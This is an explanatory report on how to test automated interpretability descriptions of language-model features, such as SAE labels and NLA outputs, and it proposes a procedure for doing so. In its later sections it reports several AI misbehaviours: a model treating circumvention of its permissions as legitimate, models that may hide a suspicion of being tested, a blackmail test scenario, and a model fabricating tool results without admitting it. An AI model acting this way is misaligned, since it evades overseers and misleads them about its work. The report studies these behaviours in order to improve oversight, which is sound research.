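A part of a language model can respond to one thing and promote another. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on sentences about business and competition but pushes the model towards words about war. It probably helps the model write phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". A description based on the passages that activate the feature would mention only business, and it could do very well in a test of when the feature is active. But someone who relied on it would wrongly expect the model to write more about business, rather than war, when the feature is turned up.

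To test such predictions, researchers can change either a component inside the model or the prompt, and look at the result.

### Swapping the values of neurons

Huang, Geiger and colleagues ran the first rigorous test of this kind in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, using the descriptions that GPT-4 had written for OpenAI's neuron project. They first checked whether the descriptions matched when the neurons were active. They took 300 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8 on OpenAI's test and had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each description. On average, the neuron was active on 64% of the examples that fitted, and only 50% of the text that activated it fitted the description. One neuron, supposedly for days of the week, was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Among these neurons, higher scores on OpenAI's test were not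 associated with better results on this one (the correlation was −0.1).

Then they tested what the neurons do. They illustrate the method with a neuron that GPT-4 describes as responding to years:

1. Give the model the prompt "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's activation.
2. Give it "The year after 2023 is", but replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one.
3. See whether the model answers "2001" instead of "2024".

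If b is the prompt that the model is reading, s is the other prompt and z is the neuron's activation on s, the neuron carries the year for this task only if

output of M(b) with the neuron set to z = output of M(s).

Huang and colleagues never found a single neuron that could change an answer in this way, so they swapped groups of neurons on tasks such as naming a country's capital or putting a verb into the past tense. They chose each group either at random, by how well GPT-4's descriptions linked the neurons to the relevant concept, or by how closely the neurons' activations followed the relevant words in the test prompts. On most tasks, the neurons chosen from descriptions had about as much effect as random ones. Neurons chosen from descriptions about numbers had more effect than random ones, but much less than those chosen by activations.

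GPT-4 had only tried to describe when each neuron is active, but accurate information of that kind can help to find the neurons that matter. The choice based on activations used only that kind of information, and it worked well. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons chosen this way produced 80% of the whole layer's effect. GPT-4's descriptions were often inaccurate. The comparison does favour the activations, though, since they came from the same words used in the test.

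Vague wording makes such experiments harder to design. More than 30% of GPT-4's descriptions contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". Huang and colleagues ask whether this description covers all Italian food or only the ingredients of a pizza. An experimenter has to answer that before deciding which result would count against the description.

### Describing what a feature promotes

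Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried to get better predictions by showing the explainer evidence of a feature's effects. The last step of a language model multiplies the activation by a matrix, W_U, to give each possible next token a score, called a logit, which the model then converts into a probability. One of their methods applies the same step to the feature's own direction, v:

w = W_U · LayerNorm(v),

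where LayerNorm is the rescaling that the model normally applies just before. The largest entries of w belong to the tokens that the feature promotes most, and the smallest to those it suppresses. The explainer reads the top and bottom 50 tokens and summarises them. Another method runs the model on 32 random passages, with and without the feature turned up, and gives the explainer the tokens whose logits changed most.

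Researchers tested each description by turning its feature up and having the model continue prompts such as "I think". They did the same with two other features chosen at random. A language model then read the description and picked which of the three sets of texts matched it, so guessing would be right a third of the time. To test whether the description also predicted when its feature was active, they had a model write sentences that should activate the feature and others that should not.

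Descriptions based on passages better predicted when a feature is active, while those based on output tokens better predicted its effects, with differences of up to 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining both kinds of evidence worked best. For Gemma 2 2B, the combined descriptions beat the best single method by 6 to 10 points on both tests.

Even so, the judge picked the right texts only about 66% of the time for features of the main activations that pass from layer to layer, and 45% to 50% of the time for features of the output that a single part of a layer adds to them. The alternatives were also easy to rule out. The description "words about war" would distinguish a feature from two random ones, but probably not from another feature that promotes words about sport or conquest.

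Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 features. The descriptions were similar for 41 features and had no clear relation for 13. For the rest, one description generalised or completed the other. For example, one feature activated on references to political events but promoted tokens about days, weeks and months. The comparison probably overstates how often the two kinds agree, because it included only descriptions that had passed both tests.

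The lists of output tokens could also help predict which inputs activate a feature. Some features seem "dead" because nobody has found a text that activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote new prompts for 1,850 of these, based on the tokens that each feature promotes or suppresses, and activated 62% of those in the main activations and 9% of the others. In 73% of the successful cases, a single token from the list was enough. Sentences that a model wrote from the descriptions accounted for only 12%, so the successes were due mostly to the lists rather than the descriptions.

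### Reading a feature's effects from the weights

Liu and Deng predict a feature's effects from the model's weights, without an explainer or example passages. Comparing the feature's encoder direction with each input token's embedding shows which tokens should switch the feature on. Multiplying its decoder direction by the unembedding matrix W_U shows which tokens the feature should promote. For one feature in Gemma 2 9B, these tokens include "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled".

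They tested the second prediction by switching features off. They paired each feature that promoted a coherent group of tokens with one that did not, choosing a feature from the same layer that had a direction of similar length and was active at the same position. Switching off the coherent feature had the larger effect on the logit of its top token in 88% to 100% of the pairs, depending on the model and layer. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for the coherent features and between 0.02 and 0.13 for the others. A change of 0.8 multiplies or divides a token's odds relative to a token whose logit is unchanged by about 2.2, while a change of 0.13 alters them by about 14%.

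This is good evidence for grade 2 claims about particular features, but those claims concern only the score of one token on the text that activates the feature most strongly. A large change in that score may not change what the model writes.

Most features also don't promote a coherent group of tokens. In the two Gemma models, only about a quarter did. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from almost none in the first layers to more than half in the last.

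Some of the other features affect attention, the process that determines which earlier tokens a model draws on. Liu and Deng used the weights to pick out features that should strongly influence attention. Removing one of these typically changed the attention pattern at least 43 times as much as removing a comparable feature. A list of promoted words or a summary of example passages would not describe what such a feature does.

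### Finding behaviour to explain

Most people who want to change a model's behaviour edit the prompt and never touch its features. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested whether descriptions of activations help to predict what such edits will do. They needed many examples of odd behaviour with known causes, so they built an automated system called CHIVE to find them. It works in four steps:

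1. The model under study (the target) answers thousands of prompts, 30 times each. Most of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time. It also writes a yes-or-no question for recognising the behaviour in a single answer.
3. Opus makes about 10 to 15 edits to the prompt, one after another, to find the cause. The target answers each edited prompt another 30 times, and a different model counts how often the behaviour occurs.
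4. A judge rates how well the experiments support Opus's explanation, and the system keeps only the well-supported cases.

In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain some code containing the function randomNum(max, min), which calculates

floor(random × max) + min,

where "random" is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and "floor" rounds down. For randomNum(10, 2), the first part gives a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 gives a result from 2 to 11. Gemma said that the result would be from 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 when Opus renamed the parameters "a" and "b". These are the approximate error rates after various edits:

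| Edit | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| "max" and "min" become "a" and "b" | 3% |
| They become "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| They become "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| Only "max" changes, to "a" | 17% |
| A comment explains what each parameter does | 73% |
| The function appears without the surrounding code | 93% |

The results support the explanation that names suggesting limits mislead Gemma, particularly when they come as a pair. They also count against the rival explanation that the rest of the code confused it. The supported explanation covers only Gemma's behaviour, not how the names affect the calculations inside the model.

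Karvonen and colleagues turned the experiments into claims that a particular edit would change a behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out results in between. The wide gap makes it less likely that chance variation leads to a wrong label. When a behaviour occurs about half the time, the difference between two sets of 30 answers has a standard error of about 13 points, so a 50-point change is very unlikely to occur by chance.

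The false claims are plausible, because each comes from an edit that Opus judged worth trying. Further checks removed claims whose causes were vague, whose edits changed several things at once, or whose results did not repeat. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B and 1,497 about Qwen3-8B.

### No uplift from three tools

Claude Opus 4.8 then read a transcript, consisting of the prompt and the target's answer, along with one claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In other runs, it could also consult one of three tools up to five times:

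- an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations;
- an NLA, which described the activations at up to 32 tokens each time;
- an SAE, which listed the 15 most active features at each of up to 32 tokens, with their descriptions.

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test on Gemma with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in place of Opus. The scores below are AUROCs for ranking true claims above false ones, so guessing would give 0.5.

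| | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two tools made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. With only the transcript, Opus was right on 73% of the true claims and 74% of the false ones. With the NLA, it was right on 63% and 81%, so it was less likely to predict that an edit would matter.

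The result held for Qwen3-8B, with Opus as the predictor, and for a version of that model that reasons at length before answering. Changing the number of tool calls or tokens made almost no difference. Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve the prompts and settings for each tool but found nothing that helped. Three of the four researchers had worked on both activation oracles and NLAs, so they are unlikely to have set out to make the tools look bad.

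### Why the descriptions did not help

Each claim connects something in the prompt with something in the answer. The tools' output nearly always mentioned both, but both were already in the transcript given to the predictor, which needed evidence of whether one caused the other. A language model searched the NLA descriptions that Opus had requested and found an explicit statement of the form "X causes Y" for only 3 of 479 true claims, or 0.6%. Searching the descriptions of every token raised this to only 1.2%, so the low rate was not simply due to which descriptions Opus had requested.

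Weaker clues were more common. Another judge, which didn't know which claims were true, found descriptions that supported the connection for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Alone, these clues gave an AUROC of 0.60, but adding them to the predictions made from the transcript improved the AUROC of those predictions by only 0.001.

In one example, Gemma was asked for a small model to build a chatbot with and recommended MiniLM, which cannot write text. The claim was that reminding Gemma that the chatbot must reply in natural language would change its recommendation. The NLA descriptions did not mention whether MiniLM could write, and the predictor correctly became more doubtful that the reminder would work.

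In the other example, a user asked what kinds of goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. It had copied the name from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the NLA descriptions were full of references to famous streamers. The predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Without the NLA, it had leaned slightly towards the right answer.

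### Training models to predict the effects of edits

Karvonen and colleagues also used their experiments as training data. They showed a model one of its own transcripts and a claim about it, and trained the model to answer yes or no. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. Both became substantially better at judging new claims, including claims based on prompts from a different source, and came close to Opus 4.8's performance.

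The training also helped with a task it had not included. The model answered a question whose prompt contained a hint, such as the user's own opinion, and then judged whether its answer would change without the hint. Before training, Qwen3-8B nearly always said its answer would change, so it was right half the time. Afterwards, it was right about 86% of the time when the hint was the user's opinion on a moral dispute, and 65% when the hint pointed to an answer to an exam question. The larger model improved by only about 5 percentage points on the moral disputes and 13 on the exam questions, mainly because it still rarely said its answer would change.

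When Karvonen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the claims about Qwen3-8B, it predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did. Qwen likewise matched Llama at predicting Llama's behaviour when trained on the claims about Llama. The models seem to have learned how a particular target tends to behave, probably without introspecting.

Training models to explain their behaviour in their own words was less successful. The explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits but made the strongest models worse at this, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong.

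These experiments also bear on whether the tools could have helped at all. Nobody knows how well a perfect predictor could do, since some effects may be impossible to foresee without trying the edit. But when Karvonen and colleagues restored the claims they had filtered out, the trained models did slightly better than Opus, by 0.015 and 0.033, so Opus had missed something that could help with those claims.

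### Empty, redundant or aimed at other questions

Under the definition of uplift, the descriptions have no predictive value for these questions and readers, because the tools did no better than the transcript alone. Karvonen and colleagues did not test shuffled descriptions, but doing so could not have changed this result.

Still, the 0.60 from the weaker clues suggests that the descriptions contained a little relevant information, most of which was already in the transcript. That figure may be too high, because the judge could see which connection it was looking for and may have found clues more easily for plausible claims.

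A description might also fail to answer these questions because the activation does not contain the answer. Bazzani and Mossing suspected this when longer training did not help their NLAs show whether a misleading hint had caused a mistake. Changing the design of the NLAs did not help either, although the same changes improved results on most other tests.

An activation can still carry a prompt's influence, which researchers can detect by comparing two runs. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) gave two models stories about moral disputes, with or without a suggestion that the storyteller was in the wrong. The suggestion lowered a small DeepSeek model's accuracy from 72.3% to 62.5%, yet a search of 500 of its answers found only 113 that openly acknowledged it. Im and colleagues then copied activations from one run into the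 other and found that a substantial part of the suggestion's influence passed through the wording of the question and "filler" tokens such as line breaks and punctuation. The three tools had only one run to describe. Karvonen and colleagues also did not let the predictors change anything, because an experiment on the target would have come too close to revealing the answer.

Im and colleagues also found a possible reason for NLAs to miss such influences. They trained a small network to edit the activations from one prompt so that the model would behave as if it had read the other. Training the network to match the other prompt's activations recovered 20% of the change in the DeepSeek model's output. Training it to match the output directly recovered 48%, although the activations matched less well. NLAs also learn by matching activations, so they may leave out small differences that have a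 large effect on behaviour, but nobody seems to have tested this on an NLA.

All three tools had done better in auditing games, where the hidden quirk comes from fine-tuning (further training on a narrow set of examples). According to Karvonen and colleagues, such training often leaves traces unrelated to the prompt. An agent trying to find a model's secret word, for example, can look at the start of the model's turn for a concept that appears nowhere in the conversation. Descriptions help here because the transcript does not contain the answer. In the CHIVE cases, the cause was usually visible among many other details, and it was hard to tell which detail mattered.

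A tool could still be useful for suggesting causes that nobody had thought of. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on four puzzling behaviours that NLAs had helped to explain, including Claude answering English questions in Russian. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. For every behaviour, the NLA's explanation was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. For the Russian answers, Claude Opus 4.1 listed faulty training data first in nine out of ten attempts. The researchers knew the solutions when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made the causes easier to guess, but the result still weakens the case that NLAs supply ideas people would otherwise miss.

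For behaviour like Gemma's coding mistake, nobody needs a description of the activations, because the whole investigation costs about $1.90 in Opus fees, plus the cost of running the target, and settles the question directly. The tools matter more when no one can run the experiment. In a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a forum version of the work, one of the researchers calls the test fair and the result evidence against the tools, but says the tools had seemed most promising for other uses. The comment gives the example of a model that avoids doing serious harm because it suspects it is being tested. Checking this by editing the prompt would require a scenario that looks real and gives the model a chance to kill someone, which is very hard to write.

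Anthropic uses these tools for such cases in its system cards, the reports it publishes on new models. One card claims that a model viewed getting round its permissions as "a legitimate strategy". Karvonen and colleagues point out that this is reassuring only if the model would have held back had it viewed the strategy as illegitimate, which is a claim about the effect of changing the model's view. They advise treating causal claims based on the tools as no more than suggestive. Most case studies in system cards also don't compare the tools' findings with what someone could learn from the transcript alone, so readers generally can't tell how much the tools added.

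## A procedure for testing a generated description

Researchers have published most of the controls a careful test needs, but in separate studies and for different kinds of description. This report proposes combining them in the procedure below and adding a term-replacement test (step 3). Nobody seems to have tried the whole procedure.

1. Split the description into separate claims.
2. For each claim, write down which results would count against it.
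3. Make a second version of the description, with invented words in place of the technical terms.
4. Fix the test texts, the questions and the pass marks before collecting any results.
5. Have a reader make predictions with each version, with no description and with shuffled descriptions. Compare the scores with the best explanation-free rule.
6. If a claim is about what the component does, change the component and see whether the predicted effect follows.

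### Claims and the results they rule out

One sentence can contain claims that need different tests. "This feature detects apologies and softens the reply" contains one claim about when the feature is active and another about its effect. Even good evidence for the first claim does not support the second.

A language model can split long descriptions into claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to extract claims from NLA descriptions, but it sometimes misjudged them, so a person should check a sample. A tester can then measure how much one claim contributes by changing only that claim and scoring the description again. In Dingeto's tests, one model made valid edits only 68% of the time, while another managed 99%. The first model failed mostly because it also rewrote neighbouring text, and these oversized edits inflated the claims' apparent importance about sevenfold.

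Step 2 matters because a label can sound exact without making clear what would refute it. If nobody can name a result that would count against a claim, there is no point in testing it further. Earlier researchers had called one attention head (a single unit of a model's attention) in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head". When Haklay and colleagues ran the model on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token got the most attention in only 42% of cases. That refutes the label if it was meant to hold for text in general, but perhaps not if it covered only the sentences in the original study. A tester could avoid this dispute by writing beforehand, "On web text, the previous token gets the most attention at least 80% of the time."

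### Replacing the technical terms

Step 3 checks whether a description's technical terms convey any information. The tester replaces each term with an invented word of the same grammatical kind, leaves the plain words alone, and has the reader answer the same prediction questions from both versions. If the score does not fall with the invented words, the technical terms did not help that reader answer those questions.

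The invented words should have no familiar roots, because a made-up word containing "syntac-" would still suggest grammar. It is also worth searching for the words online, as Cruz and Lombrozo did with theirs, and trying two or three sets in case one contains an accidental hint.

A real technical term can fail this test if the reader has never learned it, so the tester should repeat the test with definitions. Suppose the description is "active on a comma before a relative clause", and the placeholder version has "dravic clause" instead. The definition is "a clause that describes a noun, often beginning with 'who' or 'which'". Here are invented scores for two readers, where guessing would give 0.50:

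| Version | Reader who knows grammar | Reader who does not |
|---|---|---|
| "Relative clause" | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| "Dravic clause" | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| "Relative clause", defined | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| "Dravic clause", defined | 0.87 | 0.86 |

The second reader scores almost as well with the placeholder, so "relative clause" had given that reader almost no information. But the definition raises the same reader's score to 0.86, which shows that the term is jargon with a usable meaning. The bottom row checks whether readers did badly with "dravic clause" only because the word is strange. If they had, a definition would not have helped so much.

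Defining a technobabble term should add no information. Someone might define a "hierarchical syntactic-integration modulator" as a unit that modulates how syntax is integrated across levels of a hierarchy, but this only rearranges the words, as Time's answer about the dingle arm did.

The definition has to come from a textbook or from someone who has not seen the feature's activations. Otherwise the explainer could define the modulator as a unit that is active on commas before "which". That would be a new description, and it should not count in favor of the old one.

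A tester can misread the result in two other ways. A term may add nothing because the plain words already contain the same information. In "the possessive determiner 'your'", for example, a reader doesn't need the grammatical term. A language model may also use definitions poorly. Chen cites work by Sun and colleagues (2026) in which models built to choose from a list of options relied on an option's name instead of the definition attached to it. Such a model might ignore a good definition of "dravic clause", so a tester should first test the model on terms whose meaning is not in doubt.

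In the closest precedent, Dingeto edited the descriptions from an NLA. The table shows the share of the reconstruction score that remained after each edit.

| Edit | Score kept |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 89% |
| Hide function words, such as "the" and "of" | 85% |
| Replace words with synonyms | 83% |
| Shuffle the words | 37% |
| Hide content words | 4% |

Dingeto hid plain and technical content words together, so the result does not show how much the technical ones contributed. The reader was also a reconstructor that had trained alongside the explainer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewriting descriptions to be more coherent, or cutting them to two or three sentences, also lowered the score considerably, since both edits remove information. The placeholder version should therefore not tidy or shorten the description. Neither study compared readers who had definitions with readers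 who did not.

### Fixing the predictions

The claims that Karvonen and colleagues tested are a good example for step 4, because each specifies one edit and the size of the change it should cause. They set the question used to recognise the behaviour before running any experiments on it, and the model that put each edit into words was not given its result. Chen registered most of the main tests in advance, with rules for deciding the outcome, and put a dagger beside every analysis chosen after seeing the data.

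For a test of activations, the tester should record the texts, the shuffled descriptions, the smallest uplift worth having and the reader's exact instructions. Van der Ben and colleagues print their instructions, which include rating from 0 to 10 how strongly the feature would activate. Their scores for individual features changed so much from one random draw of passages to the next that a single draw is not enough for choosing between features.

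Shuffled descriptions can be a poor control if they come from nearby text. In one of Dingeto's controls, a probe was given the activation from the next row of the data, so it was expected to fail. It scored above chance because neighbouring rows often came from the same document. Using rows half the data set apart solved the problem. Similarly, an NLA's description of the next token in the same text may be nearly right for the token under test. A good description would then do little better than the shuffled one and look uninformative.

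### One feature, two descriptions

In this invented example, a feature is active in 50 texts and inactive in 50 others. All 100 texts contain a comma, but where the feature is inactive, the comma belongs to a list, a date or something similar. A reader has to decide whether the feature is active in each text. The rule that doesn't use the explanation is to say "yes" to the longer texts.

| What the reader has | Active texts right | Inactive texts right | Balanced accuracy |
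|---|---|---|---|
| No description | 25 | 25 | 0.50 |
| Explanation-free rule | 25 | 25 | 0.50 |
| Shuffled description | 26 | 25 | 0.51 |
| "Hierarchical syntactic-integration modulator" | 27 | 26 | 0.53 |
| "Active on a comma before a relative clause" | 44 | 45 | 0.89 |

If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of active and inactive texts that the reader gets right, the standard error of the balanced accuracy is

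SE = ½ √[p₁(1 − p₁)/50 + p₂(1 − p₂)/50].

The standard error is 0.05 for the modulator and 0.03 for the comma, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.43 to 0.63 for the modulator and from about 0.83 to 0.95 for the comma.

The modulator's uplift over the shuffled description is 0.02, with a standard error of about 0.07 if the two sets of answers are treated as independent. The true uplift could easily be zero, but 100 texts are too few to rule out 0.10. Telling a true uplift of 0.02 from zero would take roughly 5,000 texts, and a description that helped so little would be useful to few people. The comma description's uplift is 0.38, more than six times its standard error.

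The score depends heavily on the choice of inactive texts. A reader with the description "active on commas" would say "yes" to all 100 texts and score 0.50. If the inactive texts had contained no commas, the same reader would have scored 1.00, and this broad description would have outscored the more exact one.

### Removing the feature

The score of 0.89 does not show whether the feature has any effect on the model's output. A language model processes text from left to right, so at the comma it has not yet processed the relative clause. If the description captures the feature's role, the feature should help the model predict such a clause by making "which", "who" and "whose" more likely as the next word.

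To test this, the tester could take 200 new texts, cut each one off just after a comma on which the feature is active, and set the feature to zero there. Suppose the unaltered model gives the three words a combined probability of 0.60 on average. The tester might write down these predictions:

- Removing the feature lowers that probability by at least 0.20.
- Removing another feature that is about as active on the same commas lowers it much less.
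- Turning the feature up on commas in lists makes the three words more likely.

A fall of less than 0.05 would count against the claimed role, and so would a fall no larger than the one from removing the other feature. A fall between 0.05 and 0.20 would be inconclusive. The last prediction is useful because a model may have several features that do the same job, so removing one might change little even if it normally contributes.

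A test should penalize vague claims about a feature's effects as well as vague claims about its inputs. *From Input to Output* (2026) scores a description of a feature's effects by how much the logits change for the tokens the description covers. A token whose logit moves the wrong way lowers the score, so a description that covers too many tokens is likely to score worse. For example, "promotes words that continue the sentence" would cover a great many tokens whose logits move the wrong way.

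A claim about how parts work together needs a further experiment. Suppose someone thinks that an earlier feature responds to a noun that needs more description and switches on the comma feature, which then promotes "which". Removing the earlier feature should make "which" less likely. If the tester also holds the comma feature at its usual strength, "which" should become likely again. If it does not, the earlier feature must affect "which" at least partly through something other than the comma feature.

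### Verdicts

Each verdict applies to one claim, and only for the readers and questions in the test.

| Verdict | Evidence required | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | No worthwhile uplift, even for readers who have the definitions, on enough texts to detect one | The modulator, if more texts give the same result |
| Informative about inputs only | Uplift in predicting when the component is active, but no successful prediction about its effects | The comma description, before anyone removes the feature |
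| Informative about effects | Correct predictions of what changes when someone alters the component, better than the baselines | Removing the feature makes "which" less likely |
| Explanatory of how parts work together | Correct predictions about the steps between cause and result | Restoring the comma feature brings "which" back |

The comma description would also be "informative about inputs only" if its predicted effect did not appear. That result would still be useful for finding relative clauses, but not for stopping the model from writing them.

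An NLA's reconstruction score cannot justify either of the last two verdicts, for the reasons Šekrst and Geld give. Splitting the claims in step 1 also prevents a correct identification from counting as evidence for a guess about a state's purpose.

### What the tests cost

Paulo and colleagues estimate that predicting activations in a detection test costs about 0.6 cents per feature, so testing the four versions in the term-replacement test would cost only a few cents.

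Experiments on behaviour cost far more. A full prompt-edit investigation cost Karvonen and colleagues about $1.90. They spent 20 cents finding the behaviour, 96 cents on the experiments and 75 cents checking the conclusion. They think one check instead of five would probably be enough, which would cut the total to about $1.30. A lighter version, with fewer experiments and 10 answers per prompt instead of 30, cost about 90 cents. These prices are for explaining a behaviour, not a feature, but they indicate the scale. A million investigations at 90 cents each would cost $900,000.

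Experiments on components also take many steps. Haklay and colleagues' agent averaged 14.2 tool calls over 4.5 rounds to explain each component.

With an NLA, even producing the descriptions takes a lot of computation. It generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation takes about five million tokens. Bazzani and Mossing reduce the computation by averaging neighbouring activations and describing the average. Averaging helped to reveal facts that the model had invented, because these left traces at many tokens, but it stopped helping once the averaged stretch was longer than the invented passage. It made a model's secret word harder to find, because the word showed up mainly at the start of the model's turn.

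It seems sensible to run the steps that take little effort on every description, and to intervene on the feature when someone is going to act on its description. An engineer who plans to switch off a feature needs to know what it does, and so does a company that cites a description as the reason for a model's misbehaviour. A student accused of using AI instead needs to know whether the features counted against the essay are active on what their descriptions name.

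For the rest, testing a random sample can show how far to trust the collection. If 20 of 200 sampled descriptions fail, the estimated failure rate is 10%, with a standard error of about two percentage points.

Testing a large collection of descriptions also produces some passes by chance. Out of 10,000 empty descriptions, more than 200 would beat their baseline by at least two standard errors. About five of those should pass again when retested on new texts.

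### States that nobody can observe

Some claims are about a state nobody can check directly, such as a model's suspicion that someone is testing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise treating NLA descriptions as hypotheses and confirming them by other means. Šekrst and Geld reply that this advice works best where it is least needed, on claims about ordinary behaviour, which researchers can test by experiment. Researchers most want the tool to detect hidden motives and suspicions, but they have no independent record of these to check a description against.

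Step 1 helps here, because the claim that a model suspects a test contains at least three others:

- Some internal state differs between tests and ordinary use.
- Changing that state changes how the model behaves.
- The state is a belief that someone is testing the model.

There is reasonable evidence for the first. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took NLA descriptions at 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript as suspicious if any description referred to a test. They counted 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions as suspicious, and both were conversations about designing tests. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 sets of test prompts, and on seven of those 10 the model never voiced any suspicion. Sets only slightly above 5% are weak evidence, though, because the rate for ordinary sessions was 4%.

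To test the second claim, the tester would steer the model away from the state and record whether the model misbehaves more often. Recording whether the descriptions change is not enough, because they could track the state even if the state had no effect on the model's behavior.

The third claim is the hardest to test, because a state that responds to artificial-looking prompts could pass the same tests. The most useful cases are those where the two readings predict different results, such as a real student pasting in an exam question or a test that looks like an ordinary request. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues provide part of this evidence by including real conversations flagged as harmful, which can look like safety tests. Suspicion was rare in ordinary use overall, which counts against the state merely tracking alarming content, but a state that tracks the format of a benchmark would give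 the same result.

A lack of suspicion in the descriptions is weak evidence that the model isn't suspicious. On a test that gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the NLA detected suspicion less often than the model openly expressed it, apparently because the 50 tokens usually fell outside the relevant passage. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator could clear the model because the descriptions don't mention suspicion.

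Karvonen and colleagues recommend practising on similar questions with known answers. Bazzani and Mossing built one such set by giving Qwen3-8B clerical tasks with a broken tool. They kept the cases in which the model invented a result without admitting it, and checked whether the NLA's descriptions mentioned the fabrication. The results varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing did not use them to compare NLAs. If a method fails on cases like these, it deserves less trust on questions whose answers are unknown. Even a method that passes may fail when the state it describes is a suspicion instead of an invented fact. For now, a claim about suspicion can be rated "informative about effects" at most, and anyone who reports it should also list the competing interpretations.
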